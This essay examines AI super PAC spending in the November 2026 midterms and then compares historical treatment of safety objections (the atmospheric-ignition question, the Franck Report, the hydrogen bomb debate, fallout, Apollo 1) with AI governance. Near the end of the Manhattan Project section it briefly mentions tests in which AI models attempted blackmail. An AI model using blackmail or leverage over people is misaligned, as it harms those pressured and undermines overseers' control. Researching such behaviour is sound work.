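Donors tried to make AI matter more in the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), opposed strict regulation and drew much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Public First, which Anthropic has helped to fund, supported candidates who favoured safeguards. Sledge (2026) analysed both groups' spending in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, written for The Intercept.

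The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's figures. Of this, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill. Bores ran for Congress in a Democratic primary and lost to Micah Lasher in June. He said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

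Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on that election and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of them. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losers in those races and $28.3 million on the winners. Those totals combine the two industries, and The Intercept's figures suggest that much of the money came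 from cryptocurrency.

Public First concludes more than the election results support. Democrats won both chambers, so many Republicans lost whether or not an AI group had helped them. A fair test would compare Republicans who had an AI group's help with similar candidates in similar districts who did not. AI is also unlikely to have caused the Democrats' overall victory, because a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge on the issue (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Bores's defeat is equally weak evidence that voters dislike safety laws, since both sides spent heavily and his opponent was another Democrat.

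Data centres probably mattered more than frontier models. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' anger about them helped Democrats in important races. The industry had tried to answer that anger with appeals to patriotism. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* quotes the head of the American Edge Project saying that Beijing "is trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". Before the election, Dan Cassino, director of the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that the race with China might make data centres more acceptable to Republicans. He doubted it would be enough, because voters had not accepted higher energy prices for national security during the war in Iran.

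The new Congress therefore has a clearer mandate on electricity bills than on testing frontier models. Its members could satisfy many of the voters who were angry about AI by making technology companies pay for their own power, without changing the rules on dangerous models.

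## Safety objections in the Manhattan Project and the early nuclear arms race

Supporters of an all-out national AI effort often compare it to the Manhattan Project, because the United States won both the race for the bomb and the war. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put this first among its 32 recommendations, and all 12 members approved the report. They wanted AI and data-centre companies to get long-term government contracts and top priority for supplies, but attached no safety condition. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit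 rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Martina and Tong, 2024).

Donald Trump's officials took up the comparison. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. His department also posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", a line quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

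On 24 November 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Unlike the Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission is a science programme rather than a weapons project. The Energy Department is to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train models on it and connect them to robotic laboratories. The aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). In July 2026 the programme's size was $5 billion (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). Researchers had submitted more than 5,000 proposals by June of that year (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading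 Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

Trump's order covers security in detail. The department must vet users, protect classified data and meet cybersecurity standards. But the order has very little on what could go wrong with the models themselves, although its priority fields include biotechnology and it anticipates experiments directed by AI. The energy secretary has to report to the president every year on six subjects, and the safety of the AI systems is not among them. (An official could still mention a hazard under the last heading, which covers unmet needs.)

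The people who built the atomic bomb argued about its dangers throughout, and their superiors treated some of those arguments much better than others.

### A danger that physicists could calculate

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, worried that its heat might set the atmosphere on fire. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains how this could happen. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei normally repel each other, but at a high enough temperature they could collide hard enough to fuse. Fusion would release energy and heat the surrounding air. The reaction would spread around the world if it produced energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation.

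J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the group, went to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Years later, Compton recalled thinking that it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity (quoted in Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). He may have overstated his resolve in hindsight, but his position reverses the race argument, since he was saying that some risks would justify losing even to Hitler.

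The physicists checked, and Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, found a runaway reaction in the air very unlikely. He told an interviewer in 1982 that he had not believed in it "from the first minute", according to Nautilus. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided with enough energy. Even so, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at extreme temperatures, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains. But to heat enough air that far, a bomb would have had to burn some 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium with perfect efficiency, while the Hiroshima bomb contained only 64 kilograms of uranium.

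This objection met all three tests of legitimacy, although it was wrong. It reached the people in charge before they had built anything, they answered it with a calculation of the harm itself, and a different result could have ended the project. It also had a practical effect. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton used it as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate laboratory.

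Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is less satisfied with how the scientists checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Nobody outside the project could review the calculation, and the people who made it wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord suggests that a second team should have worked on the problem independently, and that a "red team" should have made the strongest case for stopping. His best evidence is that Los Alamos later got a related calculation badly wrong, and a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 was three times as powerful as predicted. The government's classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities are also closed to outside review.

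### Warnings about the bomb's use

Scientists who asked what the government would do with a working bomb had a harder time. In 1941, Franklin Roosevelt had reserved that subject for a small committee of senior officials. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, then told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy, according to Ord. A physicist's job therefore included asking whether the bomb might accidentally destroy the world, but not whether building it would start an arms race that could lead to the world's deliberate destruction.

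The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was famous enough to get around this rule. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of preventing an arms race. Roosevelt seemed interested, but Churchill rejected the idea. That September the two leaders agreed to have Bohr investigated to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". The Soviet Union already had spies in the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos.

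The project also continued after the race with Germany that had justified it was over. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Ord still considers the American effort reasonable, given what the Allies knew at the time. By the end of 1944, however, captured documents showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned this. He later wrote that security officers had accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union and forbidden him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Almost everyone else stayed, and the reason for the work changed from deterring Germany to defeating Japan.

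On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, finished a report on the bomb's political consequences. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of an international agreement. They wrote that secrecy would not preserve the American lead because Soviet scientists could repeat the work "within a few years". They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

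The Franck Report arrived ten days after the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had recommended using it on Japan without warning. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who may never have read it. In an attached note, Compton objected that the report left out the lives that using the bomb might save. His criticism was fair, but Franck had no chance to answer it.

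The committee did consider one part of the proposal, asking four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, whether a demonstration could end the war. They replied on 16 June that they could think of none likely to succeed. But they recommended telling the Soviet Union and other allies about the bomb before using it. In July, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, a token concession to the warning about an arms race.

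Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then wrote a petition to Truman, and 69 colleagues signed the final version. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. They also warned that the first country to use it might be responsible for "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Szilard sent the petition through official channels on 19 July. It went from Compton to an army colonel and then to General Leslie Groves, the project's director, who kept it until 1 August. By then the air force already had its orders. Truman was still at a conference in Germany and almost certainly never saw the petition.

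Groves knew that other scientists shared Szilard's concerns. In a July poll of 150 Chicago scientists, 46 percent had favoured a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb. Only 15 percent had wanted to use it in whatever way was most effective militarily.

Secrecy only partly explains the different results. Physicists could settle the ignition question with physics, but how to end a war was a matter of judgement, and elected leaders had a better claim than scientists to make it. People were dying every day, and the leaders feared that an invasion of Japan would kill many more. But secrecy also limited who could take part in the decision. Szilard could not publish the petition, write to a member of Congress about it or ask a historian to check its predictions. He depended on Groves, who wanted to use the bomb, to deliver it.

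War and military discipline shaped the early treatment of these objections more than talk of national greatness did. In 1949, when the country was at peace, objectors got a better hearing.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the Franck Report. Some American officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, or "super", which could be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion. The eight members present at the committee's late October meeting all advised against a crash programme.

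The committee gave technical reasons first. No one had a hydrogen bomb design that was sure to work, and the bomb might need large amounts of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen. The reactors that made tritium could otherwise make plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. Still, the committee estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years.

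The moral objection to the hydrogen bomb was that its explosion had no natural limit. Few military targets were large enough to need such a bomb, so it would mainly kill civilians. Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the country should never build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also on the committee, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other countries to give it up too.

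The six also answered the race argument. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from starting one, and that if the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb, America could retaliate just as effectively with its many atomic bombs. The point about retaliation addresses what would happen if America came second, which calls to win a race usually leave out.

The objection reached the decision-makers in time, and three of the AEC's five members opposed going ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not, for psychological as well as military reasons. Truman made the final decision on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. By one participant's account, he asked, "Can the Russians do it?" and, when his advisers said yes, replied that there was no choice.

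Evidence that the Soviets could not build the bomb might have changed Truman's mind. But the committee had argued for restraint even on the assumption that they might build it, and his question did not address that argument. The committee's moral and military case was heard and partly answered, but at the final stage it had little chance of affecting the decision.

Truman may still have been right to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists had begun work on one before he decided, and Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. A better design in 1951 also removed much of the technical objection. The committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s, so voters could not compare the arguments at the time.

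### Oppenheimer's opposition becomes evidence against him

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. In December the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent him a letter of charges and let him choose between resigning as a consultant and defending himself at a hearing.

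Most of Nichols's 24 charges against Oppenheimer concerned his Communist friends and relatives and his donations to Communist causes before and during the war. The last alleged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral and technical grounds, continued to oppose it after Truman decided to pursue it, and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

| Stage | Result | Treatment of his hydrogen bomb views |
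|---|---|---|
| Nichols's letter, 23 December 1953 | 24 charges | The basis of one charge |
| Security board, 27 May 1954 | 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance | The majority found his conduct "disturbing" |
| AEC, 29 June 1954 | 4 to 1 against | The majority said they had attached no importance to his opinions |
| Energy Department, 16 December 2022 | 1954 decision vacated | The secretary faulted the whole process |

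All three members of the security board agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal, but the two who voted against him thought the hydrogen bomb programme would have started sooner with his enthusiastic support. By that standard, an adviser could be a security risk for giving honest advice without enough enthusiasm. Bush, who had once told scientists to stay out of policy, testified that no board should decide whether a man could serve his country based on his strong opinions. Teller, who had raised the ignition question in 1942, told the board he did not think Oppenheimer was disloyal, but would prefer to see the country's interests in "hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

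There were other grounds for revoking Oppenheimer's clearance, and one was serious. In early 1943 his friend Haakon Chevalier told him about a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report it and then gave security officers a false account to protect Chevalier. He admitted at the hearing that he had lied. The AEC had good reason to care about this in 1954, four years after Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying at Los Alamos. Its majority relied on such incidents and on what it considered defects of character, and explicitly set aside his advice on the hydrogen bomb.

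Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb probably played a part in the decision to revoke his clearance. The government already knew about the Chevalier affair when it cleared him in 1947, and the main change since then was the argument over the bomb. Lewis Strauss, who had argued for the bomb as a commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1949, was now its chairman and pressed the case against him. The FBI also listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The AEC ruled one day before his consulting contract and clearance would have expired, so the practical gain in security was tiny. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules and run an unfair process.

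A genuine security question and a penalty for disagreement could exist in the same case, as in the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A scientist watching in 1954 could see, without working out how much each contributed, that secret advice given at the government's request could appear on a list of charges five years later.

### Fallout

On 1 March 1954, six weeks before the hearing began, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists at Los Alamos had expected a yield of about 5 megatons, but it was 15. Ord explains that the designers had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert, but it added a great deal of energy. Radioactive ash fell on more than 200 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died that September.

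The government already knew about the hazard. Reines (1947) had estimated, in the secret Los Alamos report *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, how many bombs would raise radiation worldwide to various levels, up to a lethal dose. Strauss, however, told reporters on 31 March that the islanders were well and that the boat must have been inside the danger zone, though it had been outside. He privately told Eisenhower's press secretary that the boat was probably a "Red spy outfit", though there was no evidence for this.

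The AEC also made a more respectable argument by answering safety objections on their merits. In February 1955 it said that tests had so far exposed the average American to about as much radiation as one chest X-ray. Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, argued in 1957 that the risk from fallout was small compared with the risk of falling behind the Soviet Union in weapons.

Critics answered that the average hid two problems. Strontium-90, a product of the explosions, behaves like calcium, so it passed through cows' milk into children's bones. And a small risk to each person can mean many victims in total. If fallout gave one person in 100,000 a fatal cancer, hardly anyone would notice the extra danger, but in a world of three billion people it would kill 30,000. Nobody knew the true rate, and some scientists thought very low doses might be harmless.

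The chemist Linus Pauling began a petition against nuclear testing in May 1957. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks, and in January 1958 he presented the United Nations with more than 9,000 names from around the world. Eisenhower remarked that some scientists seemed to be outside their own fields and that the protest looked "like almost an organized affair". In 1960 a Senate subcommittee on internal security called Pauling to testify and demanded the names of the people who had helped collect signatures. Pauling refused, saying they might suffer for it. The senators threatened to cite him for contempt of Congress but never did.

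The congressional investigation into who had organised the petition could not show whether strontium-90 caused cancer. But Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had held long public hearings on fallout in 1957 and 1959, at which government scientists and their critics presented rival estimates. People outside government could also collect their own evidence. In St. Louis, volunteers gathered children's baby teeth, and in 1961 researchers reported that the amount of strontium-90 in them had risen with nuclear testing. Szilard had no such hearings or independent research to draw on in 1945, when only people cleared to know about the bomb could measure its dangers.

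By 1963 President John F. Kennedy was making the objection himself, when he asked for support for a treaty to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. He conceded that the number of children harmed might seem small compared with the number harmed by natural causes, but said that "this is not a natural health hazard". The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. It took effect on 10 October, the day Pauling learned he had won the Nobel Peace Prize.

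Concern about fallout was only one reason for the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments, and Kennedy hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. The treaty also let both sides keep testing underground, and the Joint Chiefs made vigorous underground testing a condition of their support. The government had accepted the health objection and agreed to a treaty that removed most of the fallout, but the arms race continued, and the United States went on to explode hundreds more bombs.

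### The reactor near Detroit

The AEC also had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison asked for permission to build the Enrico Fermi plant, a new type of reactor, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. A small experimental reactor of a similar type had partly melted the year before.

The AEC's own safety committee reviewed the plan and wrote in a letter on 6 June that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could operate at that site "without public hazard". It recommended more experiments. The AEC did not publish the letter. Commissioner Thomas Murray told Congress about it, but on 4 August his colleagues approved construction over his dissent.

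They defended the permit as provisional. The companies could build while researchers answered the committee's questions, but would need a second approval before operating the plant. Labour unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in dissent that after a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The same difficulty arises when officials first examine an AI model after it is finished and its developer has announced a release date.

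National standing had some influence on the permit. Members of Congress complained that Britain and the Soviet Union were getting ahead in nuclear power, and a large American reactor would have helped answer them. But Strauss also wanted private companies to build the plants so that the government would not have to, and that preference explains the permit at least as well.

The warning led Congress in 1957 to give the safety committee a basis in law and to require the AEC to publish the committee's reports on reactors and hold public hearings on applications. On 5 October 1966, a loose metal plate in the plant's reactor blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The plate was part of a safety device that the designers had added late. The accident showed that the committee had been right to ask for more evidence and that a safeguard can itself cause a failure. It did not prove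 that the site was unsafe, because no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The army could forbid Szilard to publish. AI researchers may have signed confidentiality agreements, but one who resigns can describe a danger on television the same day, and scientists outside the companies can test any publicly available model. People who want to dismiss an AI critic therefore rely more on persuading others to ignore the critic than on keeping the objection secret. The difference from Szilard's case is smaller for military systems and unreleased models.

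The government also owned the bomb, whereas the main developers, intellectual property and investment in AI are private, as Poneman (2024) observes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*. An objector in 1945 had to convince the government, but an AI researcher can try an employer, a state legislature, a court or a rival company. Anthropic delayed its own training run in 2026 without waiting for the government. The drawback is that a single company can also go ahead alone. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to presidents, who can launch nuclear weapons on their own authority, though she notes that the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it. A national programme like the one proposed in 2024 would return more of these decisions to the government, which could make it easier both to order a pause and to suppress objections.

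The atomic bomb was a weapon, and the United States intended the harm it did in Japan. Most people who build and use AI want it for other purposes, so a critic can object to one use or one dangerous ability without opposing the rest. The Manhattan Project also had a definite endpoint, a working bomb, while AI developers can always train another model.

The question of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere is the most encouraging precedent, but it may be the least like AI. Teller and Bethe disagreed at first about the danger, yet they shared a theory of how nuclei behave and could work out what would settle their disagreement. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI have experiments, such as tests in which models attempted blackmail, but no equation for calculating the next model's margin of safety.

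## Safety objections in the Space Race

The White House wrote in the introduction to its AI Action Plan that America and its allies had to win the AI race, "just like we won the space race". Apollo, which put Americans on the Moon, is a clearer case of national greatness than the Manhattan Project, whose scientists built the atomic bomb to win a war. The politicians who decided to go to the Moon mainly wanted to impress the world, and some of them admitted it.

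### A race the country could win

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. A week later, while an American-backed invasion of Cuba was failing at the Bay of Pigs, President Kennedy met Vice President Lyndon Johnson to discuss how to catch up with the Soviets, according to the NASA history *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. The next day, in his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), Kennedy asked about a space laboratory, a trip around the Moon and a Moon landing, and whether any other programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win", but did not ask which would teach scientists the most.

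In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, NASA's Hugh Dryden favored the Moon landing partly because he doubted that the Soviet Union had much of a head start on it and thought American industry could overcome any lead. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, told Kennedy that a landing by 1966 or 1967 was the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviets.

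In May, NASA head James Webb and defence secretary Robert McNamara advised Kennedy that successes in space brought national prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal. Kennedy then told Congress that no other space project of the period would be "more impressive to mankind", a phrase quoted in DPLA's *International Politics*. In a recorded meeting the following year, he told Webb he was "not that interested in space" and wanted to reach the Moon before the Russians.

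Prestige gave NASA a reason to be careful as well as to hurry, because the United States launched its astronauts in public and the whole world would see a fatal accident.

### Critics of the cost and purpose

Much of the early criticism of Apollo was about money rather than safety, but it shows whether people could question a patriotic goal and be heard.

Philip Abelson, a physicist who edited the journal *Science*, argued in an April 1963 editorial that the Moon landing had limited scientific value and was drawing talent away from other research. Senators invited him to testify that June, and he told them that in his informal poll of scientists with no stake in NASA, 110 had opposed the crash programme and 3 had supported it. He had chosen whom to ask, so the poll is weak evidence of what scientists in general thought. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at Columbia University, argued in *The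 Moon-Doggle* (1964) that the country should spend more of the money and scientific effort on problems such as education and health, and that machines could do much of the exploring. Some military leaders also opposed human spaceflight, according to *Scientific American*.

Congress cut NASA's 1964 budget request by about a tenth, and in September 1963 Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that Americans and Soviets go to the Moon together. The critics may have contributed to both decisions, but Congress often cuts budgets, and Kennedy also wanted better relations with Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. Abelson's objection reached the people who controlled NASA's funding and may have affected how much it received, but it did not change the goal of landing before 1970.

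### Copper needles and a nuclear test in space

Astronomers and physicists objected that the military's early experiments in orbit could cause harm. In Project West Ford, the Air Force planned to release 480 million copper needles, each thinner than a hair and about 1.8 centimetres long, more than 3,000 kilometres above the Earth. The needles would reflect radio signals so that the armed forces could communicate even if an enemy cut undersea cables.

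Astronomers feared that the needles would interfere with their telescopes and that a successful trial would lead to larger, permanent belts. The International Astronomical Union protested in 1961. The government had scientific advisers examine the trial and promised to launch no more needles until scientists had studied the results. Its engineers chose an orbit where the pressure of sunlight would bring the needles down within a few years.

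The first attempt, in October 1961, failed because the needles did not spread out. The second, in May 1963, worked and did little harm to astronomy. The Air Force never built a permanent belt, mainly because communications satellites worked better. The astronomers' more lasting success may have been a provision of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which requires a country to consult others before an experiment that it has reason to believe could interfere harmfully with their activities in space.

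The critics of the Starfish Prime nuclear test were right about the danger. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Scientists in several countries had warned that it might disturb the radiation belts around the Earth, which the physicist James Van Allen had discovered four years earlier. Government advisers had expected any effect to be small and brief, and President Kennedy had told reporters that Van Allen said the test would not affect the belt.

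The explosion created a new belt of radiation, some of which lasted for years. It damaged several satellites, including Ariel 1, Britain's first. Officials had heard the objection and answered it on its merits, but their answer was wrong. They later cancelled Urraca, a test planned for a much higher altitude, because they were worried about satellites and about the astronaut Walter Schirra, who was due to orbit the Earth that October. So a safety objection gained force partly because the radiation now threatened the Space Race. The test ban treaty of 1963 ended such explosions.

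Military secrecy and Cold War needs explain both experiments better than a desire for prestige does, so Apollo is a better test of how the pursuit of prestige affects safety.

### Warnings before the Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Virgil "Gus" Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee climbed into an Apollo spacecraft on its launch pad to rehearse a countdown. The rocket held no fuel, so NASA had not classed the test as hazardous. That evening a fire broke out in the cabin and killed all three.

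In space, the Apollo cabin would hold pure oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, about a third of normal air pressure. Most materials burn in oxygen at that pressure much as they do in ordinary air. On the pad, engineers filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure outside, so that they could check for leaks. This gave a fire more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air. George Low, who took over the spacecraft programme after the accident, wrote in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that at this pressure "even steel can be set on fire".

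Several people had warned about parts of the danger, according to two NASA histories, *Chariots for Apollo* and *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*.

| Date | Who gave the warning | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Emmanuel Roth, in a study for NASA | Even supposedly flameproof materials would burn in pure oxygen | NASA kept pure oxygen and tried to limit what could burn |
| 1964 | Frank Hendel, a scientist at the company building the spacecraft | Fire was an especially great hazard on the launch pad | Tests on the pad continued with pure oxygen |
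| December 1965 | Samuel Phillips, Apollo's director | The company's work was late and below NASA's standards | The company made changes; NASA did not tell Congress |
| September 1966 | Hilliard Paige of General Electric | The spacecraft could catch fire on the ground | The programme manager replied in December, enclosing a plan to control materials |
| December 1966 | Thomas Baron, a quality inspector | Poor workmanship and broken safety rules | NASA interviewed him; the company dismissed him |
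| January 1967 | Charles Berry, NASA's medical director in Houston | Hazardous materials were harder to remove than from earlier spacecraft | The fire came three weeks later |

NASA had safety reasons for using pure oxygen and an inward-opening hatch. A mixture of gases would have needed heavier and more complicated equipment, and could have given astronauts the bends if the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, partly because engineers feared that a quicker one might open by accident in space. In 1961 the hatch of Grissom's Mercury capsule had blown open after splashdown, and the capsule sank.

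Phillips reviewed North American Aviation, the main spacecraft contractor, because it was behind schedule and over budget. In the *Phillips Report* (1965), he told the company's president that he was "definitely not satisfied". His team found that NASA's inspectors caught many faults that the company's own inspectors had missed. The warning reached people who could act on it, and by April 1966 Phillips thought that North American was moving in the right direction. But he had treated bad workmanship mainly as a cause of delay and expense. He also thought the company could do the job better with fewer people.

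Baron had much less authority. He inspected spacecraft for North American in Florida and filed so many complaints that his department ran out of forms. In December 1966, while he was in hospital, his roommate, a NASA technical writer, passed his fears on to the agency. A NASA inspector interviewed him twice. Managers decided that most of his complaints were the company's business and asked North American to look into them. The company dismissed him on 5 January. NASA copied his 57-page report on 25 January, and a senior manager received it on the 26th, the day before the fire.

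According to a local journalist, North American's head of quality control in Florida agreed that most of the faults Baron had listed were real but called him "too much of a perfectionist". A NASA engineer said that if the agency had acted on all his complaints, nobody would have reached the Moon until 2069. These remarks concern Baron's temperament more than the spacecraft. *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* defends NASA's treatment of him on the grounds that he had no proof of a fault serious enough to cause a disaster. That may be true, but asking North American to investigate itself was a poor way to find out whether such a fault existed.

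None of this evidence shows officials accusing Baron or Paige of disloyalty. The managers also wanted to get the crew home alive. They answered Paige's objection in writing, but the materials plan they sent him did not make the test on the pad safe.

### The investigation and the hearings

NASA set up a review board of eight people, six of them from NASA. The board's chairman told the agency that about 1,500 people were supporting the work. Investigators took apart a nearly identical spacecraft for comparison. The board finished its report of almost 3,000 pages on 5 April, less than ten weeks after the fire.

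The Apollo 204 Review Board never identified what started the Apollo 1 fire, but an electrical arc was the most likely cause. In its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the board described the test conditions as "extremely hazardous" and said the organisations in charge had failed to recognise this. The cabin was full of flammable material. Rising pressure held the inner hatch shut, so the crew could not have escaped. There was no plan for a fire inside the spacecraft and no fire or medical team standing by. The board found that the manufacturer had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished and had issued 623 more afterwards. NASA had released 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure at 5:30 the evening before the test, although the board did not think they contributed to the accident.

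Critics blamed the Apollo 1 fire on the race to the Moon. Senator William Fulbright attacked the "inflexible, but meaningless, goal" of landing by 1970, and *The New York Times* called the timetable senseless and dangerous. There is good evidence that haste contributed. NASA's George Low wrote that managers had lost proper control of changes "in the rush to prepare Apollo for flight". NASA Administrator James Webb later told senators that engineers already knew about some of the redesigned spacecraft's improvements at the time of the fire, but could not have made them without a major change to the schedule.

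The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) instead attributed the fire to overconfidence after years of safe tests with pure oxygen. NASA's deputy administrator, Robert Seamans, had admitted that past success had "dulled" people's alertness to fire, according to Time's *Locking the Fire Doors*. NASA also thought it had removed everything that could start a fire.

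Each explanation covers part of the failure. The deadline explains why engineers left out known improvements and were still changing the spacecraft on the pad. It explains less well why hundreds of trained people, including the astronauts, did not see that the test was dangerous, because classing a test as hazardous takes no time, even if the precautions that follow do.

Congress held hearings from February to May. Acting on a reporter's tip, Walter Mondale of Minnesota asked about the Phillips report, and NASA at first denied that it existed, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Mondale complained that the agency habitually withheld information about management while "swamping Congress with engineering details." NASA and company officials had argued over whether the document was a report or only notes, although Phillips's team had called it a report at least ten times. NASA testified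 that Phillips's findings had nothing to do with the fire, but Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy pointed out that the spacecraft had been on the production line during his review.

When Baron testified in April, members of the House Subcommittee on NASA Oversight repeatedly asked who could confirm his claims, according to the transcript in *Investigation into Apollo 204 Accident* (1967). He named a colleague who, he said, knew exactly what had caused the fire. The colleague denied it, which damaged Baron's credibility. But his former employer had already told the subcommittee that he was "about half right".

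The senators concluded that safety had to come first "even at the expense of target dates". They also defended having a date, arguing that without one the programme would take ever more time and money. Brooke and Percy, both Republicans, went further, writing that landing after 1969 for the sake of safety "would in no way be a political or technical disaster". President Johnson kept the goal, but NASA postponed its crewed flights.

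### Twenty-one months without a crewed flight

Engineers designed a new hatch that opened outward in seconds. They removed or shielded flammable materials, burned mock-ups of the cabin to see how fires spread, and used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad. NASA classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous and created a flight safety office outside the programme's chain of command. Congress added an outside panel of safety advisers. The astronauts took part in the changes, and NASA promised not to fly a crew until they were satisfied.

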